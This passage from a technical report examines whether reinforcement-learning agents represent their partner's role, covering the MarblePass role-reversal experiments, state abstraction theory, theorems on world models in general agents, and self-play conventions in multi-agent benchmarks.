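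A closer control would also help, because the asocial version removes both the partner and the delay, which makes it impossible to tell which of them made the difference. The control could be similar to the lever that replaced the partner for some of Warren and colleagues' chimpanzees. In MarblePass, a marble could roll in from the left by itself after a delay. Agents trained this way would also have to wait, so waiting could not explain any remaining difference between them and the role B group.

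### Missing knowledge or interference?

Even if the waiting hypothesis is correct, the agents may still have known something useful about role A. Someone who has driven in Britain for twenty years may drift into the wrong lane in France more often than someone learning to drive there. She knows which side the French drive on, but she has a strong habit that the learner lacks.

The same thing could easily happen in MarblePass, because PPO learns only from actions that the agent actually tries. If pretraining left an agent with a 1% chance per step of leaving its waiting position while the marble is still on the left, it would never set off in about 45% of 80-step episodes (0.99 to the power of 80). With a 10% chance per step, it would almost always set off. These numbers are only illustrative, but a modest difference in habits could delay the first rewards by a long time, regardless of what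 else the agent has learned. Once the rewards come, PPO's limit on each update slows the change further.

The agents from role B could have had some useful knowledge of the partner's role (a positive P in the formula above) but lost more through interference than they gained from that knowledge. The single experiment cannot rule this out. Concluding that P is zero requires assuming that interference is small, but Kovač and colleagues explain the result by interference.

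The group experiment is more informative on this point. Agents that have played both roles of six other tasks have learned that they sometimes have to act first, so they should be less likely to wait for a marble that is right next to them. The role B group no longer lagged behind, as one would expect if the interference had mostly gone. Any useful knowledge of role A could then have helped these agents, but there was no sign that it did. A small benefit and a small amount of interference could still have cancelled out, but this would be a coincidence.

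The more serious weakness of the group experiment is its small size. With eight runs per group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one and a half times the typical variation between runs. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate benefit. The same problem applies to the chimpanzees' non-significant gain, and neither result shows that the learners gained nothing.

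By definition, a bird's-eye representation has to be usable from either role, so an agent that has hidden knowledge about its partner but cannot use it after taking over the partner's role does not have one. The negative results are therefore more relevant to whether the agents had a bird's-eye representation than to whether they represented their partner in any way. But "usable" should not mean that the agent can overcome every old habit immediately. A child who understands a game from both sides may also hesitate for a moment after switching, and we would not conclude that she had never understood it.

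There is also some evidence that the agents could use information about a partner. In another experiment in the same paper, Kovač and colleagues rewarded agents for eating an apple only if the partner could not see them do it. Agents that could see the partner did better than agents whose input left the partner out, so they must have used its position or the direction of its gaze. They still did worse than agents that had no partner to hide from. The agents had the same design and the same kind of exploration bonus as those in MarblePass, so the MarblePass agents' networks could probably register a partner too. It is more likely that the MarblePass agents failed to learn about role A because role B gave them little reason to.

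The MarblePass agents probably did not acquire much readily usable knowledge of their partner's role. The evidence that they learned nothing about their partner is much weaker, because Kovač and colleagues measured only how quickly the agents learned the new role and did not examine what their networks stored.

### How far do the results generalise?

Kovač and colleagues tested role reversal on only one task, MarblePass, and in one direction, from role B to role A. They used the other six tasks just for extra training, although each also has two roles the agents could have switched. Moving agents from role A to role B of MarblePass would have been particularly useful. These agents would be used to acting first and would have to learn to hold back, so the waiting hypothesis predicts a different pattern of errors. If they also failed to benefit from their first role, a habit specific to role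 B would be a less likely explanation.

All the agents learned by PPO, with the same type of network and the same type of exploration bonus. Kovač and colleagues chose the bonus because it did best in a pilot test in which a partner pointed at the correct object and the agents did not have to divide a task into roles. They suggest that such simple bonuses may have been an important reason for the learning failures. Training agents to predict what they would see next, for instance, would give them a reason to anticipate the partner's push even when doing so earned no extra apples.

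The scripted partner may be the most important limitation. Because it reliably does its part, an agent can treat the marble's arrival as a regular feature of the room, as in the transition function T₁ from the first part of this report. Knowing what the partner was trying to do would be more useful if the partner sometimes failed to push the marble or pushed it into a corner. Kovač and colleagues list scripts among their simplifications and defend them as a way to isolate particular social abilities. This is a sensible way to begin, but it removes much of what might lead an agent to represent its partner's side of the task.

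It also complicates the comparison with children. The children in the experiment by Fletcher and colleagues worked with other children, who can hesitate, make mistakes and complain, and they had three years of experience with people. The most experienced agents in MarblePass had trained in 13 small environments. If children benefit from switching roles and these agents do not, the difference could equally come from how they learn or from what they had experienced before the test.

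The experiments therefore leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning can produce a bird's-eye representation, and Kovač and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They present role reversal as one of several case studies showing how researchers can use their software, and they suggest that future work look for ways to direct an agent's attention to its partner's role. They also tested language models, including GPT-4, as agents in the same kind of room, but only on simpler box-opening tasks that did not require them to switch roles.

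The Help study adds only limited independent support because three of its four authors also worked on the MarblePass study, and the agents in both learned by PPO, worked with scripted partners and acted in very similar rooms. A weakness in this shared design could affect both studies. They complement each other, since Help tested agents before they had any practice in the new role and MarblePass tested how quickly they learned it. As of December 2026, there is no known replication of either experiment and no published follow-up that repeats the MarblePass test with other algorithms or partners. Kovač and colleagues have made their code public, so the missing controls would be fairly easy to add.

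## Why does training favour the simplest solution?

An agent in role B of MarblePass can get every apple by following a rule: if the marble is here, push it into the machine; otherwise, wait. Kovač and colleagues concluded from their role-reversal results that the agent finds the simplest way to solve the task. A short derivation shows why the agent earns no extra reward by learning more than this rule, as long as the partner's behaviour is fixed.

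### How a fixed partner disappears into the environment

The transition function T₁, introduced earlier, averages the partner's fixed policy π₂ into the way the room behaves. The learner's expected reward is an average of the same kind. If a is the learner's action and b the partner's, it is

R₁(s, a) = Σ π₂(b | s) · R(s, ⟨a, b⟩), summed over all b

If the learner follows a policy π₁, the probability of an episode is the product of π₁(a | s) · T₁(s, a, s′) over its steps, and the expected reward at each step is R₁(s, a). The partner's policy π₂ and the true transition function T affect the learner's return only through the averages T₁ and R₁. If two interactions start in the same way and have the same T₁ and R₁, every policy has the same expected return in both, even if the partners behave differently.

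There could be three versions of the marble room. In the first, the partner pushes the marble with probability 0.2 at each step, and every push sends it across. In the second, the partner pushes with probability 0.4, but half of the pushes fail. In the third, there is no partner, and the marble rolls across by itself with probability 0.2. The marble arrives with probability 0.2 per step in all three rooms, since 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 × 0.5. An agent that could see only its own side would have the same kind of experience in each room, so no learning algorithm could teach it which room it was in. But to take over role A, it would need to know how often a push works, and in role B it could learn only the product of that rate and how often the partner pushes.

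The actual MarblePass agents could see their partner, so these rooms would look different to them. The two-part rule would still work equally well in all three, and an agent that could tell them apart would earn nothing extra. One small qualification is that an agent gains a little by waiting in a good spot, because the reward shrinks with time. The partner's position could help it choose the spot, but if the marble rolls in a straight line, the marble's row would help just as much.

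This works even when the partner's behaviour is complex, as long as the same π₂ applies in every episode. The scripted Helper in the 2021 study reacts to where the agent stands and looks, but the agent's position and gaze are part of the state, so the Helper averages out too. If partners differed in ways that changed the agent's own best action, the agent would benefit from telling them apart.

### What the value estimate gains from watching the partner

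The two-part rule specifies what the agent should do, but an actor-critic agent also has to estimate how much reward is coming. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.951 five steps away and 0.904 ten steps away. The agent should therefore estimate a higher value when its partner is about to push than when the partner is still walking towards the marble, although it should wait in both cases. If the two situations are equally common and the agent cannot tell them apart, its best single estimate is about 0.928, which is wrong by 0.023 each time. Training reduces such errors, so the agent has some incentive to track its partner's progress.

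The incentive is weak, however. An agent that failed to notice it had lost its chance of an apple would misjudge the value by about forty times as much. The value estimate also requires only a countdown to the apple. The agent could base this on the distance between the partner and the marble, without representing the partner as something that wants an apple or could trade places with it. Improving its value estimates might lead an agent to predict its partner's next action, but does not require it to understand the partner's role as one it could play.

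An agent may have information about its partner even if its reward does not require any, because training does not necessarily remove information the agent doesn't need. A network starts with random weights, which pass many kinds of information from its input into its memory. Training changes the weights that affect the agent's actions and value estimates. It may leave the rest mostly unchanged, unless the memory is too small to hold everything or the designers penalise large weights. The MarblePass agents' memory of 128 numbers is fairly large for such a small room. The derivation shows what information these agents could ignore without losing reward, but not whether they ignored it.

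### What can an agent safely ignore?

The theory of state abstraction deals with this question for a single agent. An abstraction sorts states into groups and treats all the states in a group as the same. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier methods into one framework (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the single-agent version of the decision problem above). They distinguished five types of abstraction by what each preserves, listed here from the finest to the coarsest:

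- the rewards and transition probabilities, which make up the whole one-step model;
- the value of every action under every policy;
- the value of every action under the best policy;
- the best action and its value;
- the best action only.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) explains that the finest type puts two states in the same group only if every action has the same reward in both and the same chance of leading to each group. In role B, the first four types would have to keep information about the partner's progress, because it affects how far away the apple is, but the coarsest could drop it. The two-part rule is an abstraction of the coarsest type, since it treats all the states in which the agent should wait as one.

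*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, gives an example in which the variables an abstraction must keep depend on what it is meant to preserve. An agent moves around a grid, and the state consists of its coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. The best action depends only on X. To preserve the value of the best action as well, an abstraction must keep both X and Y. To preserve the values of all actions, it must also keep the colour, because one action, which a sensible agent never takes, changes the colour and carries a penalty that depends on the current colour. The counter is irrelevant in all three cases.

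An agent that knows only X can act perfectly if someone gives it the right policy, but it may not be able to find that policy itself. The coarsest abstraction merges states with different values, and Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can then settle on a suboptimal policy. They add that methods that search directly for a policy may still work. So an agent can need more information to learn a task than to perform it, which is another reason to expect that trained agents retain more than the two-part rule.

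Walsh and colleagues' transfer method finds the relevant features of several source tasks and keeps any feature that was relevant in at least one of them. If role B is the only source task, the method discards features that matter only in role A.

A related idea applies to agents that plan with a learned model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such an agent should spend its limited capacity on the parts of a model that it will use. Their definition relies on the Bellman update, which takes a guess v about the value of each state and computes a new one:

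new v(s) = expected value of [r + γv(s′)] when the agent follows policy π

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of guesses about the value of each state if, under every policy, they update each guess in the same way. Any model equivalent to the true one works just as well for planning with those policies and guesses, so the agent can use a simpler one if it exists. Grimm and colleagues show that as more policies and guesses are added, fewer models remain equivalent, until only the true model is left.

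For a role B agent, however, this "true model" is T₁, which already has the partner's behaviour averaged into it. Suppose each participant has six actions, giving 36 joint actions in every state. If a scripted partner always does the same thing in a given state, the learner can only bring about six of them. Adding more role B policies will determine what the model must predict after those six, but not after the other 30. Some of these gaps are harmless, because a marble presumably rolls the same way on both sides of the fence. But role B does not require the agent to model what would happen if the partner acted differently.

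Grimm and colleagues argue that their principle underlies several successful systems, including MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The tendency to leave out the partner's role is therefore unlikely to be specific to PPO or to agents that do not plan. It is not necessarily a fault either. These agents were trained to get apples in role B, and a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

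### Shortcuts and the meanings of "simplest"

A simple solution and a richer one can earn the same reward, so reward alone does not explain why training would end with the simple one. The explanation also requires some bias towards simplicity in the way neural networks learn.

There is good evidence of such a bias in image recognition. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn easier features once these are enough to classify the training images correctly. For instance, a network may rely on the background and then fail to recognise the same object somewhere else. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. The paper notes that similar problems are known in animal psychology and education, so shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems.

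The comparison with MarblePass is helpful but imperfect. A background is a misleading cue that happens to go with the right answer in the training images, whereas the marble's position is exactly what a role B agent should respond to. The two-part rule will keep working with any partner that delivers the marble. It is a shortcut only in the sense that the designers meant the task to involve collaboration and the agent can succeed without collaborating. Reinforcement-learning agents also generate their own training data, unlike image-recognition models. Once an agent has a simple policy that works, it rarely encounters situations in which a richer one would do better, which could strengthen the bias towards simple solutions.

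"Simplest" can mean several things, and they do not always favour the same solution:

| Meaning | What it favours in role B |
|---|---|
| Shortest description | "Marble here: push; otherwise: wait" |
| Fewest inputs used | A rule that depends only on the marble, or one that merely counts steps |
| Fastest to learn | Whatever first leads to reward by trial and error |
| Closest to existing habits | The policy that requires the least change from what the agent did before |

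A rule can be short but hard to learn. Neural networks often struggle to tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, although the rule can be stated in one sentence. Counting steps uses very little input but requires memory. Which solution is fastest to learn depends on the training set-up, including any bonus for exploration, and which is closest to an agent's existing habits depends on what those habits are.

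Kovač and colleagues do not say which meaning of "simplest" they intend. They explain the slow switch to role A as the result of habits. If this is right, the agents had not learned the shortest rule, which would have sent them straight to the marble, perhaps because another solution was easier to find.

The shortest description can also depend on the range of tasks. Describing both roles adds unnecessary length for an agent that only plays role B. But if an agent has to play both roles in hundreds of games, a general account of how roles fit together might be shorter than hundreds of separate rules. A bias towards short descriptions would then favour the bird's-eye representation, although the agent would still have to be able to learn it.

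### Two shortcuts in other SocialAI experiments

Kovač and colleagues also ran experiments in which the partner had information that the agent needed. In the pointing experiment, the agent faced two objects, such as two boxes, and only one gave access to an apple. If the agent used the wrong one, both became blocked. Once the agent made eye contact with its partner, the partner pointed to the correct object.

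The agents trained on boxes, switches, levers, marbles and generators. They also learned to use a door, but only in a task with a single door and no partner. The test combined the two skills, with two doors and a partner pointing to the correct one. The agents succeeded in 95.2% of training episodes but in only 45.2% of test episodes, about what they would have achieved by picking a door at random.

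These agents must have used their partner's pointing, because they could not otherwise have reached 95% with two objects to choose from. But they must have learned to use it only for the objects they had practised on, as if they had memorised "go to the box that the partner points to" and four similar rules. A person who understands pointing could follow it to a door without learning a separate rule for doors.

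The agents may also have failed because of how they learned about doors. During training, every door they saw was the right one, and nobody was ever there to point at it. The asocial version was meant to teach them how a door works, but it may also have taught them to head for any door they see. An agent with this habit would choose correctly about half the time even if it had a fully general understanding of pointing. To separate these explanations, researchers could train agents on two doors marked in some other way, so that the agents learn that doors can be wrong before they have to rely on pointing.

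The pattern was the same when the partner used words. Agents succeeded in 95.9% of training episodes when the partner named the colour of the correct object, and in 71.4% when it said "cold", "medium", "warm" or "hot" depending on how close the agent was. The second rate was lower because success fell to zero in two of the eight training runs. Neither group of agents could use the words to choose between two doors.

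GPT-4, which learned from a few examples in its prompt rather than by trial and error, chose the correct box in 75% of 20 test episodes after seeing examples with boxes. It chose correctly in 55% after seeing only examples with other objects and a single box without a partner. This result is weak evidence about language models in general, because the difference is only four episodes and later models are far more capable.

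In the imitation experiment, the agents took a different shortcut. There was only one object, and the agent had to work out how to use it. After eye contact, the partner demonstrated the correct action, such as pushing the object or switching it on, then ate the apple and put everything back. The agent had one chance, because using the object the wrong way blocked it for the rest of the episode. Kovač and colleagues trained agents on five kinds of object and tested them on a door, which the agents had never seen before.

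Different agents received exploration bonuses of different sizes. Agents with the largest bonus, four times the smallest, usually made eye contact with the partner but did badly at the task, apparently because they watched too much. Agents with the smallest bonus mastered the training tasks while ignoring the demonstrator. None of the agents did well with the door.

The agents could ignore the demonstrations because a box always opens the same way. Once an agent has learned by trial and error how to use each of the five objects, a demonstration adds nothing. The agent needs to remember only five facts, which it can store permanently in its weights. If the correct action for each object had varied between episodes, the agents would have had to watch the demonstrations.

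The results with different bonuses also show that what counts as simplest depends on more than the task. All the agents had the same task, but a fairly small change in their rewards determined whether they paid attention to the partner. More attention did not lead to imitation, though. The new object was a door, whose code had never appeared in the agents' input, so even an agent that had watched carefully might have failed because its network had never learned to process that code.

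### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

However, there may be a limit to how much an agent can achieve with shortcuts. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, meaning an approximation of the transition function.

Their theorem concerns agents that receive a goal as part of their input. A goal may consist of several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of steps is its depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability, where δ is the agent's failure rate. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent learned or how it works internally.

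The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know what an agent has learned about the chance that a marble arrives while it waits. We give it a goal that it can achieve by either turning left and then seeing the marble arrive at most k times in 100 waits, or turning right and then seeing it arrive more than k times in 100 waits. A competent agent will choose the likelier option, so its first move shows whether it expects more than k arrivals. If k is very low, it will turn right. We then raise k until it switches to turning left. If it switches at around 20, it is behaving as though the chance is about 0.2. By repeating this for every state, action and next state, we can reconstruct the transition function from the agent's choices.

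For a transition with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, the goals have up to 201 steps and the agent always does as well as the best possible policy, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true value. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the estimate is still within about 0.07. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have more accurate models, even if they often fail.

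Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the conditions of the theorem. They also proved that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

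The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not choose its actions at random. Two papers relax these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that agents do well on average, and proves that they also need a certain kind of memory.

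Nayebi's result about memory applies to the marble room. Suppose an agent is facing away from its partner, and its view is the same whether the partner has just pushed the marble or has not yet set out. We ask it to bet on whether the marble will arrive within five steps. The probability that it will is 0.9 if the partner has pushed it and 0.1 if the partner has not set out. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the two cases must make the same bet in both, so it will bet on the less likely outcome in one of them. It loses about 89% of the achievable success rate in that case and nothing in the other, or 44% on average. Agents that do well at enough bets of this kind must therefore remember what the partner was doing.

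### Does the world model include the partner's role?

The theorems do not apply to the MarblePass agents as Kovač and colleagues trained them, because these agents had only one goal. In role B, the agent never has to bet on when the marble will arrive, and its best action is to wait regardless of the arrival time. Nayebi states this limitation as "Necessity is task-relative." Theorems of this kind can only show that an agent must represent the distinctions it needs for its goals.

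If we trained a role B agent on enough goals to satisfy the theorems, its choices would reveal T₁. If the state includes the partner's position, T₁ includes how the partner moves in each situation, so the agent would have to predict its partner well. This would be an advance on the two-part rule. But T₁ covers only the consequences of the agent's own actions given the partner's usual behaviour. It does not cover what would happen if the partner acted differently, or if the agent were the one pushing from the left.

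Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. The fence keeps a role B agent out of the left side of the room, so their theorem does not apply to what the agent knows about acting there. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) has a similar limit. It proves that agents that do well at tasks involving the actions available to them must have a partial world model covering those actions. The partner's actions are not available to a role B agent, so this result does not show that the agent models them.

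Even a perfect predictive model might not represent that the partner's push moves the marble. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can achieve any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. If the partner's push and the marble's movement always occur in the same step, an agent can predict both without representing one as the cause of the other. In role A, however, the agent would need to know that the push causes the movement. Richens and colleagues contrast achieving new goals with adapting to a changed environment, which does require causal knowledge. Switching roles is more like adapting to a changed environment, because the agent's actions and its partner's behaviour both change.

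Cifuentes's extension has limits that also matter for MarblePass. The goals in the proof refer to the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not necessarily need to know the underlying world. The proof also gives the agent unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered. A MarblePass agent sees only 49 cells, has 80 steps and earns less the longer it takes.

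Finally, in these theorems, an agent "contains" the transition function in the sense that someone could work it out by giving the agent a long series of carefully designed goals. Richens and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the agent uses this information, for example to plan. A bird's-eye representation has to be usable from either role, which is a stronger requirement.

The theorems are therefore compatible with the derivation at the start. With one role, one goal and a fixed partner, an agent can leave its partner out of its representation. With enough goals, it has to predict what its partner will do. It has to know the partner's job only if some of its goals depend on that job, as they would if it had to play both roles. The six extra tasks in the group version of the role-reversal experiment were a small step in this direction, but 13 environments with one goal each fall far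 short of what the theorems require.

All these results also assume that the environment's probabilities stay the same throughout training. That is reasonable for a scripted partner. If the partner is also learning, π₂ changes during training and so does T₁, so a rule that worked well with the partner's old behaviour may stop working.

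## Do agents that learn together understand each other better?

Suppose a second learner replaced the script in role A of MarblePass. At first it would push the marble across only by accident, perhaps once in fifty episodes, and its partner in role B would gain little by waiting. As it improved, waiting would become the right choice, even though the marble, the fence and the machine had not changed. This is the moving-target problem, also called non-stationarity. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), single-agent algorithms lose their theoretical guarantees when the other agents are learning too. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that the problem is worse the less the agents know about each other's policies.

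Agents that learn together seem to have more reason to model their partner than agents that learn alongside a scripted one, because a learning partner's behaviour can change. But two learners may settle on behaviour that is easy for both of them to get right, and then neither needs to know much about the other.

### How a convention forms

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers. They get one point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. Two strangers can only choose at random, which earns them 0.1 points on average. Agents that train together (known as self-play) learn to get the point every time.

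Suppose both agents start by choosing every lever 10% of the time, and by chance one of them drifts to choosing the third lever 12% of the time. Its partner now earns 0.12 points on average by choosing the third lever and about 0.098 by choosing any other. The partner learns to favour the third lever, which raises the first agent's average score for choosing it too, and this continues until both always choose it. In another training run, the agents might settle on the seventh lever. The result is a convention, an arbitrary pattern of joint behaviour that works only among agents trained together. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, the agents failed to coordinate.

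By the end, each agent only needs to know to pull the third lever. Its partner was essential to learning this rule, but the rule contains no information about the partner. In this game, learning together leads to an even narrower egocentric representation than the one a role B agent needs in MarblePass, since the agent doesn't have to look at anything.

Hu and colleagues then changed the game so that one lever paid only 0.9 points. Self-play agents never choose it, because they can agree on a lever that pays more. Agents that have not trained together should choose it, because they cannot tell the other nine levers apart and would average only about 0.11 points by picking among them at random. Hu and colleagues got agents to choose the 0.9-point lever by shuffling the labels of the identical levers separately for each agent during training, so that the agents could not settle on one of them.

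Conventions also form in more complicated games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes them as the regularities that self-play agents acquire, and gives Hanabi as an example, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Agents that score well together in Hanabi fail with partners trained separately.

### Measuring whether an agent uses what it sees

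A high score does not show whether an agent is following a convention or responding to its partner. One way to find out is to measure how much its actions depend on its observations, using a quantity called mutual information. For an observation X and an action Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ], summed over all pairs of x and y

Here p(x, y) is how often x and y occur together, and p(x) · p(y) is how often they would if they were unrelated. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

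Suppose a role B agent in MarblePass sees the marble within reach half the time. If it always pushes when the marble is there and always waits otherwise, its observations and actions share 1 bit, because each determines the other. If it does the wrong thing 10% of the time, they share about 0.53 bits. If it pushes at random, they share nothing. They also share nothing if it always pushes, because its action never varies. For the same reason, the actions of an agent that always pulls the third lever have zero mutual information with everything, even though the agent coordinates perfectly.

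### Predicting partners without watching them

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, designed a game that seems to require agents to model each other. In the Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action at every step and predict what the other three will choose. Each agent sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step. All four share the reward

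R = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ 1[âᵢ = a₋ᵢ], summed over all agents i

where N is the number of agents, âᵢ stands for agent i's predictions, a₋ᵢ for the others' actual actions, and 1[·] counts the matches. Nothing else in the game matters, so the only way to earn reward is for the agents to predict each other correctly.

The researchers trained four kinds of agents with PPO, ten times each. Only some had a recurrent memory. Some were "blind", meaning they received no observations, not even of their own past actions. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed a fixed rule.

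| What the agents had | Score with training partners | Score after two were replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory only | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Neither | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The agents with neither observations nor memory are the most revealing. Their network receives the same input at every step, so its action probabilities don't change from step to step. Others can predict such an agent reliably only if it nearly always takes the same action. The agents therefore solved the prediction problem largely by becoming predictable, which they could do because their actions had no purpose in the game except to be predicted.

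Agents that could see their neighbours did only slightly better, and they seem to have used much the same solution. The mutual information between their observations and actions was low, as was that between their memory and actions. The maximum was 8 bits, since each agent makes four choices (one action and three predictions) among four options. Low values are expected when agents stick to a few actions, so they confirm that the agents had a convention. The agents' memory could still have held information about their partners, because the measure covers only information that affects what an agent does.

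The size of the drop after the replacement is hard to interpret. The reward adds up all the agents' predictions, but the replacements' rule specifies only their actions, not their predictions, so some of the drop may come from having fewer good predictors. Comparing the four kinds of agents is more informative. Those that could watch their new partners and remember what they did were not clearly better off than those that could do neither (the confidence intervals overlap), so training together had not taught them to use that information.

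### When a partner's behaviour varies

The agents could learn to use it, however. Tessera and colleagues trained new agents from scratch beside two partners that moved through the four actions in a cycle. At step t, partner i chose action

(i + ⌊t / k⌋ + φ) mod 4

where k is the number of steps for which it repeats an action, φ is a starting offset drawn at random in each episode, and "mod 4" means that it returns to action 0 after action 3. With i = 0, k = 3 and φ = 1, for example, the partner would choose 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and so on.

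A blind agent cannot know where such a cycle started. An agent without memory can see the last action and guess that it will be repeated, which is right two times out of three in this example, but it cannot tell when the switch is due. An agent with memory can count the actions until the switch. Agents with memory learned to predict the cycles, those without it did worse, and the blind ones failed. The mutual information between actions and both observations and memory was much higher than before.

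These partners did not learn, but the agents could not treat them as a fixed part of the environment, as agents could with the script in MarblePass. The random offset changed the right prediction from one episode to the next, so the agents had to find out which version of the partner they were facing. Whether a partner is learning appears to matter less than whether its behaviour varies in a way that affects the agent's best action.

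What the agents learned was still modest, since predicting the next action is only the second rung of the ladder from the beginning of this report. These partners had no goals or abilities to represent, so predicting them was the same problem as predicting a light that changed colour on the same schedule.

### Benchmarks that agents can solve without looking

If agents take shortcuts in a game that rewards only prediction, they may also take them in the standard benchmarks. Evidence of this already existed for the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of 14 battle scenarios in which each learning agent controls one unit, such as a soldier. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only their own identity number and the number of steps since the battle began, so they could not see friends, enemies or the map.

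These agents did worse overall than agents with normal input, but they won just as often on several maps and failed to learn a good policy on only four. Every battle began with the same units in the same places, and little after that was random. In a fully predictable game, some fixed sequence of moves for each agent always does at least as well as any other policy, so a team can memorise its moves and repeat them.

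Ellis and colleagues therefore randomised the units and starting positions in a second version. They also argued that a test of coordination needs "meaningful partial observability", where one agent sees something relevant to another agent's choices that the other can't see or infer. In MarblePass, by contrast, a role B agent can see the marble arrive and doesn't need any information that only its partner can see.

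Other benchmarks have similar problems. In the MaBrax tasks, multiple agents control different parts of one robot's body. Tessera and colleagues found that even agents with no input could make some progress in several of these tasks. In the game Hanabi, agents did use their observations, but those without memory scored about as well as those with it. The version tested showed agents the whole discard pile, so they may have had less to remember.

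### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

The most direct test of a convention is to pair agents from separate training runs, but poor results do not always mean that their conventions clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in Overcooked, a benchmark based on a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, agents scored 163 on average with their training partners and 59 with partners from other runs.

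One possible reason is that the agents had different conventions, such as who fetches the onions. Another is that a new partner left a plate somewhere unusual, and the agent had never learned how to respond. To separate these explanations, Gessler and colleagues collected situations that arose when agents from different runs played together. They started training episodes from those situations, but still trained each agent only with its usual partner. This way, the agents could get used to unfamiliar situations but could not learn another pair's conventions.

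In Counter Circuit, scores with new partners rose from 59 to 140 and scores with training partners rose to 184, so the gap between them fell from 104 to 44 points. In another kitchen, Forced Coordination, the gap fell from 61 to 8. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the original gap came from unfamiliar situations. This seems right for those two kitchens, but in a third, Coordination Ring, the gap fell only from 118 to 71.

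The same objection applies to some of the agents in the Prediction Game. After the replacement, those that could see their neighbours received unfamiliar observations, which might have confused them. The blind agents received no observations, yet their scores fell about as much, so unfamiliar input cannot explain their decline.

Gessler and colleagues also built a second version of Overcooked in which conventions matter more. The agents can see only part of the kitchen, and in several layouts only one of them can see which recipe to cook. In one layout, that agent can press a button to show the other the recipe, for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoided the penalty by inventing signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. They scored 154 together but −55 with new partners, who did not know the signals and delivered the wrong dishes. Training from unfamiliar situations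 raised the score with new partners only to −17.

The cook in such a pair responds to its partner, unlike an agent that always pulls the same lever. But it may have learned only that a certain ingredient on the counter means a certain soup. It would not have to represent that its partner has seen a recipe, or that the pair needs the signal because the cook hasn't seen it.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

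In a larger study from 2026, Tessera and colleagues audited 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks to find out how trained agents succeed in them. They trained agents with and without memory, using ordinary PPO and a version called MAPPO, in which the value estimates used during training draw on information from all the agents. They then computed six quantities:

- **Memory gap:** J(with memory) − J(without memory), where J is the average score.
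- **Observation–action relevance:** I(O; A), or how much the current observation reveals about the action.
- **History–action relevance:** I(H; A | O), or how much the agent's past adds to that.
- **Private information flow:** I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ), or how much agent i's history τᵢ and current observation reveal about agent j's action, beyond what agent j's own history and observation reveal.
- **Action–action coupling:** I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ), or how closely two agents' actions at the same step go together, given what both can see.
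- **Directed action information:** I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ), averaged over all steps, or how much agent i's past reveals about agent j's next action, beyond agent j's own past.

The vertical bar means "given", so I(X; Y | Z) is how much X still reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. If a role B agent responds only to the marble's position, once we know that position, its partner's latest push reveals nothing more about what the agent will do. The researchers also divided each information measure by the uncertainty in the action, which gives a share between 0 and 1.

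Estimates of mutual information are often above zero even for unrelated data. To correct for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within every episode, which destroys any real connection with observations or partners but preserves the frequency of each action. They counted a result only if it was higher than the average for the shuffled data. For memory, they also required a statistically significant gain in score. The table gives the number of scenarios that met each criterion.

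| Benchmark | Memory helps | Teammate's information helps predict actions | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple moving particles) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
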